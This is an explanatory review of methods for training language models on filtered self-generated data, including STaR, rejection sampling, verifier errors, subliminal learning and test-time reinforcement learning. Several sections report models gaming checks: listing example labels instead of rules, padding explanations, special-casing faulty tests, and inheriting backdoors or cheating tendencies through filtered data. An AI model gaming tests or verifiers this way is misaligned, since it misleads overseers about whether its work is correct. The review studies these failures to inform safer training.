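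Hase and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels, assuming that hard questions were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. In science and mathematics, models trained on easy questions were more accurate on hard questions than models trained on hard ones once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. This supports filtering, since a weak teacher can easily be wrong on more than 20% of hard questions.

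In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained both problem solvers and supervisors on MATH levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five levels. On their better training data, a 34-billion-parameter solver scored 32.2% after training on the easy levels and 35.4% after training on every level. The supervisors were reward models trained on solutions to the easy problems, and they remained useful for ranking solutions to the hard ones. When a reward model weighted the votes among 1,024 solutions, accuracy reached 52.5%, compared with 46.0% for a plain majority vote over 256.

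Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalize to harder problems better than solvers do, because checking a solution is easier than producing one. This is encouraging for training supervisors, but they assumed high-quality human supervision on the easy problems, and a weak teacher's labels may not be as good even after filtering.

Later tests were less favourable. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how language models perform, using results from more than 4,000 models for each of six datasets. Their formula, which comes from educational testing, gives the probability that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly:

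P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*)))

Researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap widened, and some models ended up worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, training on the easiest tenth helped with nearby groups but not with the harder half. Training on the hardest questions also often failed to help with easy ones.

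In most of these datasets, human ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to difficulty for models. The questions that Hase and colleagues counted as hard may therefore have included many that were easy for their models. Filtering with a weak teacher removes questions that are hard for that teacher, so Kordi and colleagues' measure is closer to the shift that filtering causes.

The experiment is also severe. Dividing a dataset of 1,170 questions into ten leaves 117 for training, and the training made five passes over them on models that were already instruction-tuned. Some of the losses may come from overfitting to such a small set. A filter also rarely leaves questions of only one difficulty level.

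Results from other kinds of training are mixed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), reinforcement learning on hard problems also improved results on easy ones, but models trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports the opposite for on-policy distillation, in which a student writes answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to each word. Grade-school problems and very hard problems both gave substantial gains, with final averages less than two points apart, though a mix of difficulties gave broader improvement. Because the teacher gives feedback on every word, even an easy problem can teach the student a good deal about how to reason.

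### Hard questions and unfamiliar ones

Some hard questions use the same rules as easy ones but take more steps. In one of Hase and colleagues' examples, a model given problems with two or three steps then solved one with eight. Others require rules that no easy question uses. A filter that drops the longest algebra problems leaves shorter ones that use the same rules, but one that drops most counting and probability problems may remove some rules from the data entirely. The mean difficulty of the remaining questions does not show whether this has happened.

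The student may already know a rule that is missing from the data. Zhou and colleagues describe a problem about arranging ten coloured plates around a circular table so that the two green ones are not adjacent. The solution has to correct for plates of the same colour and for rotations of the table. A model with 3 billion parameters got the answer wrong in all six samples, but it made both corrections and answered correctly when run without randomness. Hase and colleagues similarly explain their own results by saying that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has and need not teach it new skills. This explanation gives no reason to expect easy examples to help a student that lacks the knowledge.

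Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a much larger change of subject. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter model the figure was 67%, although another method reached 75% on that model. None of the training data concerned computer security, so the larger model must have supplied most of what the probe needed.

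A student trained only on easy examples can't learn to ignore a misleading cue that never appears in them. When Canavan and colleagues added a character who endorsed one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by more than ten points for most methods. On statements by politicians, a probe trained on number comparisons followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. It was also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics, so its confidence didn't reliably indicate which questions it could answer.

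## Keeping reasoning whose final answer matches: STaR and rejection sampling

When questions have known final answers, a developer can have a model write its own training examples and keep those whose final answers match the answer key. Which examples this filter removes depends on how reliable the key is, and some flawed examples pass even when the key is perfect.

### The STaR loop

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to teach a model to reason without a large collection of human-written solutions. They needed only questions, the final answers and about ten worked examples.

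1. Show the model the worked examples and then a new question. It writes a chain of reasoning and a final answer.
2. Keep the chain if its final answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. Keep the new chain if it ends in that answer, but delete the hint from the stored prompt, so that the example looks as if the model had solved the question unaided.
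4. Fine-tune the original model on both sets of chains.
5. Use the fine-tuned model to write the next round of chains, and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

The hint in step 3 keeps the loop from stalling. Without it, a question that the model always fails would never enter the training data, so the model would learn nothing from it. Given the correct answer, the model can reason backward. In one demonstration, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct among five options. The reasoning that follows is that the answer should be a place that holds groceries before checkout.

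Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, it scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. STaR without hints raised the score to 68.8%, although it used only 69.7% of the questions for training. Adding hints raised the share of questions used to 86.7% and the score to 72.5%, about the same as that of a model 30 times larger fine-tuned directly on the answers.

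Hints helped much less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They raised the score from 10.1% to 10.7%, and hinted chains made up only 0.5% of the dataset, so even when given the answer, the model could rarely write a chain that led to it. On whole-number addition, hints mostly changed the order in which the model learned. With hints, it learned sums of several lengths at once instead of having to master one length before making progress on the next.

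### Rejection sampling and its link to reinforcement learning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses no hint and draws more samples instead. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which a model generates several varied responses to a prompt, the responses are ranked, and the model is fine-tuned on the best one or few. People or a reward model can do the ranking, so the method also works without an answer key. If there is a key, the ranking only separates right answers from wrong ones.

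Both methods approximate reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for any other. Let *J* be the expected number of questions the model gets right. The direction in which to change the weights to raise *J* is

∇*J* = Σᵢ E[ 1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ) · ∇ log *p*(*r*ᵢ, *ŷ*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) ]

Here *x*ᵢ is a question, *y*ᵢ is its answer key, and *r*ᵢ and *ŷ*ᵢ are the reasoning and answer that the model samples. The reward, 1(*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ), is 1 if the sampled answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The rest of the expression is the change that fine-tuning on the sampled text makes, which raises that text's probability. Deleting the failed chains and fine-tuning on the others is therefore the same as multiplying each chain's contribution by its reward.

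The match is exact only for a first small update on fresh random samples. Zelikman and colleagues used the model's most probable chain instead of a random one, and made many updates on the same batch. Hinted chains match even less closely, because the model saw the answer before writing them.

The number of solutions kept per question also affects how much each question counts. If the model solves a question with probability *p*, its term in the formula equals *p* · ∇ log *p*, so questions that the model usually solves get more weight. A developer who keeps sampling until every question has exactly one correct solution removes the factor *p*. A question solved 10% of the time then counts ten times as much as it would in plain reinforcement learning. This helps counter the bias toward easy questions, but it also gives more weight to questions whose answer key is wrong.

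Reinforcement learning can also learn directly from failures, which filtering discards. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's report on a model for robots and other physical agents, describes a common version that samples 16 responses to a question and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Wrong answers then score below zero, and training makes them less probable.

Tencent's developers use both methods. They first apply reinforcement learning, then have the resulting model answer a large pool of questions four times each. They keep a response if its answer is good enough and another language model finds the reasoning coherent and grounded in the image, and they prefer cases where the four samples agree. This leaves about a million examples. The developers use them to fine-tune a checkpoint from before any of this training, because they consider the output of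 the reinforcement-learning stage too narrow to build on. They found one round sufficient.

Some recent methods also use hints. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes a solution, and a copy of the model with private information about the correct solution gives feedback on every word. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) used a diagram of the reasoning steps as the private information and examined places where the model and its informed copy disagreed strongly on a mathematics problem. When the researchers let the informed copy continue from those places, some continuations contained a phrase such as "an error", which suggests a correction. Others referred to the diagram, which the model being trained would never have. The researchers concluded that the informed copy introduced shortcuts more than it corrected errors.

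### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. On each attempt, the model gives the keyed answer to 70% of the correctly keyed questions and to 5% of the wrongly keyed ones. With one sample per question, the filter keeps 665 correct labels and 2.5 wrong ones on average. About 0.4% of the kept labels are wrong, compared with 5% in the key. The filter works because a model that reasons independently rarely makes the same arbitrary error as the key.

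The model has failed 285 correctly keyed questions and 47.5 wrongly keyed ones. If, with hints, it can write a chain that reaches the marked answer for 80% of these, that adds 228 correct labels and 38 wrong ones. The share of wrong labels rises to about 4.3%, close to that of the unfiltered key.

| | Kept with a correct key | Kept with a wrong key | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 665 | 2.5 | 0.4% |
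| One sample, then a hint | 893 | 40.5 | 4.3% |
| 20 samples, one solution kept per question | 950 | 32 | 3.3% |
| 20 samples, all matching solutions kept | 13,300 | 50 | 0.4% |

Many of the hinted errors replace a right answer. If the model is as accurate on the 50 wrongly keyed questions as on the rest, it first answers 35 of them correctly, and the filter rejects all 35. The model then receives the wrong answer as a hint and produces an argument that reaches it on 28 of the 35. Those 28 arguments go into the training data.

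CommonsenseQA contains questions of this kind. In one that Zelikman and colleagues describe as fundamentally ambiguous, Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the reader must say where he might have been. The options include an airport and a train station, and the answer key lists the train station as correct. A model that reasonably picks the airport will then get the train station as a hint and have to justify it. The test questions come from the same source, so some of the gain from hints on this dataset could come from learning the conventions of the people who wrote the key. The arithmetic results do not have this problem, because each sum has only one correct answer.

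Drawing more samples has a similar effect to hinting when the developer keeps one solution per question. The chance of matching a wrong key at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so about 32 of the 50 wrong keys gain a supporting chain. If the developer keeps every matching solution, the share of wrong labels stays at 0.4%, because correctly keyed questions yield 14 times as many solutions each. But then easy questions dominate the data. (The table treats every correctly keyed question as equally hard. In practice some would remain unsolved after 20 attempts, and the share of wrong labels would be slightly higher.)

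Sampling hard questions more often, as Tong and colleagues proposed, makes wrong keys even more harmful. A wrongly keyed question looks extremely hard because the model "fails" it 95% of the time. If the developer collects solutions in proportion to the failure rate and samples until every question reaches its target, the 50 wrongly keyed questions supply 14% of the training solutions, almost three times their share of the questions. Capping attempts or dropping questions that the model very rarely solves reduces that share, but also removes some of the hard questions that the method was meant to keep.

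A weak teacher's answer key may be wrong far more than 5% of the time. If it is wrong on 300 of the 1,000 questions and the other figures stay the same, 3% of the labels kept after one sample are wrong. With hints, 27% are wrong, which removes nearly all of the filter's benefit. If a hint always led the model to the key's answer, every question would stay in the data with whatever label the key gives it.

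These figures assume that the model seldom makes the same mistakes as the teacher. If it shares the weakness that causes the teacher's errors, it might give the teacher's wrong answer 60% of the time, and 27% of the labels kept after a single unhinted sample would then be wrong. With hints, the share of wrong labels could be lower than these figures, because a false conclusion can be harder to justify and a hint for a wrong answer may therefore succeed less often than a hint for a right one. This is likely in arithmetic, where a faulty step usually changes the result, and less likely for a question about what someone probably meant.

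### Training against a faulty verifier

In reinforcement learning, the program or model that checks answers is called a verifier, and its errors affect training in different ways depending on whether they are random. Suppose a verifier rejects a correct response with probability *α* and accepts a wrong one with probability *β*, whatever the response contains. The expected reward is then

*β* + (1 − *α* − *β*) · P(correct)

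With both error rates at 10%, the reward still rises with accuracy, but at 80% of the original slope and with more noise. When the two rates add up to 100%, the reward no longer depends on accuracy. Blum and Mitchell's co-training theorem has the same condition.

Wrong keys and incomplete tests do not behave like this. A wrong key makes the same error every time the model attempts the question, and a test suite that omits a case accepts every program that fails only there. The model can therefore learn to produce the errors that pass. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this makes the model worse. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the checked-answer training that Lambert calls the newest type of post-training.) They write *p* for the share of responses that the verifier accepts and *q* for the share of accepted responses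 that are wrong, so the share of correct responses is

*p*(1 − *q*)

This assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. If training raises *p* from 60% to 80% and *q* from 10% to 40%, the reward rises by 20 points, but the share of correct responses falls from 54% to 48%.

Training affects *q* in two ways. First, wrong responses that pass receive the same reward as correct ones, so the more common they are, the more they influence each update. This always pushes *q* up. The second effect depends on the model. Training favors whatever distinguishes correct responses from rejected ones, such as a certain style of solution. If that feature is even more pronounced in the wrong responses that pass, *q* rises further. If it is less pronounced in them, training can lower *q* despite the verifier's errors.

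Moya and colleagues cite a case from inductive reasoning, where a model sees labelled examples and must state the rule behind them. Models trained this way often skipped the rule and listed each example's label. The verifier accepted these responses because it only checked whether they gave the right labels for the examples shown. In Moya and colleagues' own experiments, including one with a language model, reward rose while correctness fell.

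Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record, which contains the prompts, the responses and the verifier's verdicts, can't show whether the accepted responses are correct. Take any training run in which some accepted responses are wrong, and imagine a second world in which the same responses are all correct. The verifier would have given the same verdicts and the model would have made the same updates, so the two records are identical. No method that uses only this record can tell the two worlds apart, however long the training lasts. The proof does not rule out detecting the errors with outside knowledge, such as a person's reading of the responses. When they added audits, meaning true verdicts on some of the accepted responses, they could reduce the number of accepted errors and increase the number of correct responses.

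The accuracy lost to a faulty verifier depends on what the verifier ignores. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried an extreme case on questions about charts, with a reward that checked only the format of the response and so accepted any properly formatted wrong answer. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its starting value. Accuracy improved by 0.172 for each unit of added reward, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 when the reward took the answer into account. An answer key with 5% errors is much closer to a reward that takes the answer into account than to one that checks only format, so the format-only results show the worst end of the range.

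### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even with a perfect answer key, the filter doesn't check how the model reached its answer. Zelikman and colleagues point out that a model that cannot reason still gets about 20% of five-option questions right. Simple rules, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, raise this to about 30%. The filter keeps all the reasoning chains that come with these correct answers.

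Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on 60% of questions and guesses at random on the rest. With five options, it guesses correctly on another 8% of questions, so about 12% of the reasoning chains kept for training are unsound. With two options, it guesses correctly on another 20%, and a quarter of the kept chains are unsound. Judges that pick the better of two responses face two-option questions, and *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes training judges on reasoning filtered this way. Zelikman and colleagues note the same weakness for yes-or-no decisions and leave open how to filter out the bad reasoning.

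Drawing more samples per question makes the problem of lucky guesses worse. In 20 random guesses among five options, at least one is right 99% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues increased the randomness of sampling as a substitute for hints, the model produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and the trained models were consistently worse than those trained with neither hints nor the added randomness. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. The model was small and reasoned poorly to begin with. Tong and colleagues got large gains from sampling many solutions to mathematics problems, which suggests that the danger is smaller when a model is stronger and the answers are hard to guess.

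The chains that pass can still be better than what the model wrote before STaR. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after STaR, and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank the explanations. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the STaR version higher. They were also 74% more likely to prefer it to explanations written by people, which Zelikman and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of the human explanations. However, the workers judged which text best justified the answer, and a text can justify an answer persuasively without being the real basis for it. Some chains with correct answers also had obvious faults. They described a property that the answer must have and asserted that the chosen option had it, without explaining why.

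*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared checking an outcome with checking an explanation. It used a task in which an exact program could score the explanation, including whether it cited the features that determined a decision. Training on this exact score for 150 steps raised the average from 0.731 to 0.871 on cases the model had not trained on. After training on the outcome alone, the average was 0.714, and the model could learn nothing from the outcome in 137 of the 150 steps.

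A model can learn to exploit a partial check on its reasoning. One version of the verifier tested only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the decision. The explanation passed because a longer list is more likely to include the features that matter. Tencent's second language model, which screens reasoning for coherence and shortcuts, is also a partial check, and models trained on its selections will tend to keep whatever faults it misses.

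### Traits that pass through filtered data

Correct outputs can also carry dispositions unrelated to the task. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, called it subliminal learning, and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design.

1. Tell a teacher model in its instructions that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
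2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and discard every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instructions about the animal. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's. Each list is an acceptable continuation, so a filter that checks responses one by one removes nothing.

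The size of the effect depends heavily on how developers train the student. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named cats 3% of the time when they updated all its weights, and up to 87% of the time when they trained only a low-rank adapter, a small add-on that can change each part of the model in just a few directions. Using more lists and adding penalties that keep the student close to its starting point also strengthened the transfer. Adapters and such penalties are standard tools, and one might have expected them to limit side effects.

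Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had earlier argued, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that the effect exists only because of such adapters (LoRA is the usual kind) and only at certain sizes. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size and found that transfer fell steadily as adapters grew. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to produce the effect. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends on context. A student trained on lists from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training and in 13% without them, compared with 9% for the untrained model. A developer who tests a student under unfamiliar instructions could therefore miss a trait that appears in normal use.

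Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. According to their theory, if teacher and student begin with the same weights, a small step toward imitating any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student toward the teacher in general. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. They trained many students on number lists and compared each with control students whose teachers had no animal preference.

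| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the animal. The first three rows come from models with only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different models often appeared after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. The shared starting point mattered less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every word instead of from finished text. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

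A small teacher and a larger student cannot share all their weights, so the usual weak-to-strong arrangement offers some protection against the teacher's dispositions passing to the student. STaR and rejection sampling offer much less, because the model that writes the examples and the model that learns from them usually come from the same base model. In Tencent's procedure, any disposition that the model acquired during reinforcement learning could pass into the fresh model through a million correct solutions. Nobody has shown that this happens in that procedure, and most of the evidence for this kind of transfer concerns preferences for particular animals.

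Researchers have begun to test more serious traits. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports subliminal transfer of better letter counting, a backdoor, and a tendency to cheat on an agentic task. The effect was sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), students of a misaligned teacher became more misaligned but did not reach the teacher's level. Misaligned students trained on an aligned teacher's answers, however, became as aligned as that teacher.

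Ordinary text can also carry a trait, and the base model then matters less. In the phantom transfer experiment, which Feng and colleagues repeated, a teacher with a hidden fondness for something such as the United Kingdom answers everyday requests. A language model told what to look for filters the answers for even subtle signs of that fondness, yet a student trained on them still picks it up, sometimes even when the student and teacher come from different model families. Later work found that the filtered answers keep faint traces that people and language models can often spot by reading, so the preference spreads partly because the filter misses them.

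Selecting training examples can be enough to pass a teacher's bias to a student, even if the teacher wrote none of them. Logit-linear selection starts with existing pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. It measures how much the biasing instructions raise the teacher's relative preference for the preferred response in each pair, then keeps the pairs where the rise is largest. A student trained on these pairs acquires the bias. The experimenters chose the pairs for this purpose, whereas a model that filters data for correctness makes a different selection. But any preference that affects its choices could reach the student in the same way, even if every example it keeps is correct.

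### Honest code that teaches cheating

In the animal experiments, the trait is unrelated to the task. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) studied a trait that the filter was supposed to remove. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. For example, the faulty test might expect 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing a special case for the faulty one.

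1. They told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and said it would get no reward otherwise. It cheated in 28% of its responses.
2. They drew ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats. A language model did the grading, and the researchers checked samples by hand and caught two or three cheats that it had missed. The final set had 146 examples.
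3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on what was left.

Although trained only on honest solutions, the model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts, cheating went down.

The likely cause is the reasoning that preceded the honest code. The model mentioned the tests in half of its reasoning chains, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model was asked for code that returns the largest of three numbers. It decided from a faulty test that the code should sometimes return the first number instead, but then wrote code that returned the largest. A filter that checks only the code keeps this example, and training on it makes the reasoning more likely along with the code.

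The same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but it reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated a great deal to begin with. In every model, however, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Because part of the effect also appears in other base models, Azarbal and colleagues conclude that it can't be purely subliminal. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data, so part of it may still be subliminal.

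Azarbal and colleagues also report that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only cheating examples. A reader objected that the comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction to pass the tests, and a model can learn from such data to cheat only when it is given that instruction. The objection weakens the comparison but does not affect the main result. A more important gap is that the researchers did not train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning is needed. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think it explains why frontier models cheat today.

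STaR's hints involve the same change of prompt. The model sees the answer while writing its reasoning, and the developer deletes the answer from the prompt before training. If the coding result also applies to hints, the student could learn to settle on a conclusion first and then argue for it, even when every answer key is correct. Keeping the original instruction in the training prompts avoided the problem in the coding experiment, but keeping the hints would be of little use because the student has to learn to solve questions without being given the answers.

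## What happens when filtering and training are repeated

STaR, like many later methods, repeats its cycle of sampling, filtering and training. A bias that does little harm in one round can compound over several. How fast it compounds depends on whether the filter is a fixed outside check or agreement among the model's own answers. With either filter, the model retrains on its own output, unlike in a chain of models where each student becomes the next one's teacher.

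### A fixed outside filter

Suppose a filter accepts answer *y* with a fixed probability *a*(*y*). Suppose also that retraining is ideal, so the new model gives each answer exactly as often as it appears in the kept data. If *p*ₜ(*y*) is the answer's probability after *t* rounds, then

*p*ₜ₊₁(*y*) = *p*ₜ(*y*) *a*(*y*) / Σ_z *p*ₜ(*z*) *a*(*z*)

Each round multiplies an answer's probability by its acceptance rate, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

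For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. The filter accepts the correct answer half the time and the wrong one 80% of the time, perhaps because the wrong one reads more fluently. After one round, the correct answer's share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.32), or 48%. After five rounds it is 12.5%, and after ten it is about 1%.

The same rule can improve a weak model. If the filter accepts the correct answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 50% of the time, a model that starts at 10% accuracy reaches 54% after five rounds and 92% after ten.

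In the long run, the answer with the highest acceptance rate takes over, and the model's original accuracy only affects how long that takes. Even a filter that accepts the correct answer at the highest rate on 90% of questions will, with enough rounds, make the model wrong on the other 10%, including questions it used to get right. A stricter filter doesn't help if it halves the acceptance rates of both correct and wrong answers, because their proportions among the accepted answers stay the same. Filtering also can't introduce an answer the model never gives, however high its acceptance rate would be.

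If several answers share the highest acceptance rate, they all remain and every other answer disappears. Ferbach and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024 for models retrained on outputs that people prefer. The model's average reward rises to its maximum, and its outputs lose their diversity.

### Tests with imperfect verifiers

Real retraining uses a limited number of samples, and training on one question changes the answers to others. Experiments and more detailed theory show how much of the simple rule still holds under these conditions.

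*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested how good a verifier has to be for a single round of filtering and training to help. The researchers trained a transformer on arithmetic, had it generate new examples, and trained another model on the examples that a verifier selected. They scored verifiers on a scale where random selection gets 0.5 and a perfect verifier gets 1. With random selection, the new model did worse than the generator, even when trained on 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the generator had trained on. With that much data, the new model beat the generator if the verifier scored about 0.6.

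A modest verifier can therefore help at first. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens later in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The true weights are *θ*\*, and the verifier has its own estimate of them, *θ*_c. It accepts a data point if the point's value is close enough to what *θ*_c predicts.

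In one round, the filter has two effects. It discards extreme values, which reduces the random error left over from a small original dataset, but it also pulls the kept values toward the verifier's estimate. The model improves if the first effect is larger. Over many rounds the random error matters less and the pull continues. For a suitable choice of inputs, Yi and colleagues prove that

E‖*θ*ₖ − *θ*_c‖² ≤ *ρ*²ᵏ E‖*θ*₀ − *θ*_c‖² + noise

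where *θ*ₖ is the model after *k* rounds and *ρ* is a constant below 1. The noise term vanishes if the number of kept examples per round keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at the verifier's estimate, wherever it started. If that estimate is exactly right, the model converges to the truth. If it is slightly off, the model improves at first and then levels off or gets worse, and if it is far off, the model ends up worse than it began. As in the simple rule, a stricter verifier changes the speed but not the destination.

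Yi and colleagues saw this in simulations, where a biased verifier drew the model to its own estimate over 60 rounds. They also took an image generator trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times. The verifier was a second network trained to tell real images from generated ones. For each digit, they kept the 10% of images that the verifier rated most real, so that digits that are easy to draw would not dominate the data. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best retrained generator scored 21.2, compared with 17.6 for one trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, quality fell severely. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the gains stopped early or reversed.

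Their language test is less informative about bias. A small model summarised news articles for 15 rounds, and the researchers kept the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The score rose, then levelled off. But they also used this word overlap to evaluate the final model, so they would not have detected any harm that it doesn't measure.

The number of examples also matters, as the noise term suggests. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on the same amount of reward-filtered data each round improved at first and then got worse. When the amount grew each round, models generally improved, and more smoothly, though some also got worse after very long training.

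### When the model's own agreement is the filter

With self-consistency, the model is its own teacher, so the filter changes whenever the model does. Suppose a developer keeps an answer only if a second sample from the same model agrees with it. An answer's acceptance rate is then its own probability, and the update rule becomes

*p*ₜ₊₁(*y*) = *p*ₜ(*y*)² / Σ_z *p*ₜ(*z*)²

If the correct answer starts at 45% and a single wrong answer has the other 55%, the correct one nearly disappears in four rounds. The table compares this with the fixed filter in the first example.

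| Round | Correct answer, fixed filter | Correct answer, self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 45% |
| 1 | 48% | 40% |
| 2 | 37% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 17% |
| 4 | 19% | 4% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

The fixed filter multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by the same number each round. Self-agreement squares the ratio, so when the wrong answer is more common, the correct answer's decline speeds up with each round. A correct answer that starts out more common gains equally fast, rising from 55% to 96% after four rounds.

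A correct answer that starts far below 50% can still come to dominate if the errors are scattered. Suppose it starts at 30% and 14 different wrong answers have 5% each. The correct answer rises to 72% after one round and 99% after two, without any true labels. But this rule can only amplify the answer that was most common at the start, so for a supervisor that gives one of two verdicts, the correct verdict has to start above 50%.

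In practice, the label is usually a majority vote among many samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why that label can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or the samples may happen to favour a different answer. For questions with two possible answers, let *B* be 1 if the most probable answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let *V* be the probability that a vote among *m* samples picks the less probable answer. The probability that the label is wrong is

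*U* = *B* + (1 − 2*B*)*V*

If the model gives the correct answer with probability *ρ*, then *V* is at most exp(−2*m*(*ρ* − ½)²), so it shrinks quickly as *m* grows. More samples make the label more reliable if the most probable answer is right, because *U* then equals *V*, and less reliable if it is wrong, because *U* then equals 1 − *V*. For example, when the correct answer has a probability of 45%, a vote picks it about 28% of the time with 33 samples, about 21% with 65, and less than 0.1% with 1,001.

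Across a set of questions, the label error rate approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is wrong as samples are added, and further sampling can't reduce that share. These questions can't be identified from the votes, because a wrong answer can win by as large a majority as a right one. When Wang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with 16, 32 or 64 samples per question, more samples made the labels and the model's accuracy steadier, as the theory predicts.

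### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, the best-known form of this loop. The model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers.

1. Sample 64 responses to each question.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each response with that answer and 0 to the others.
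4. Update the model by reinforcement learning on 32 of the responses.
5. Repeat with the updated model, so that the labels can change as the model does.

Zuo and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, the 500-question test set. On MATH-500 it nearly matched a copy trained on the same questions with their true answers. Training on one mathematics test also improved results on others. The method did not help on graduate-level science questions, where the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

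A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, exceeded the limit of the simple rule. After training on a set of competition problems, its average accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote among 16 of its original responses. The labels must therefore have improved during training, which is possible because learning from one question can help with another. Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the 3,072-token response limit rather than from better reasoning. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the model's responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620 while its accuracy rose from 26% to 71%. Wang and colleagues also cite studies in which meaningless rewards improved models, and others that trace gains to test questions in the pretraining data.

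The gains are smaller where the model knows less. On the hardest level of MATH-500, the same model rose only from 22% to 39%. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues found that the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1%, but lowered the 3B version's from 53.6% to 46.0% and the 1.5B version's from 39.5% to 10.9%. They measured accuracy at the end of training, so the figures reflect any collapse that followed an early gain.

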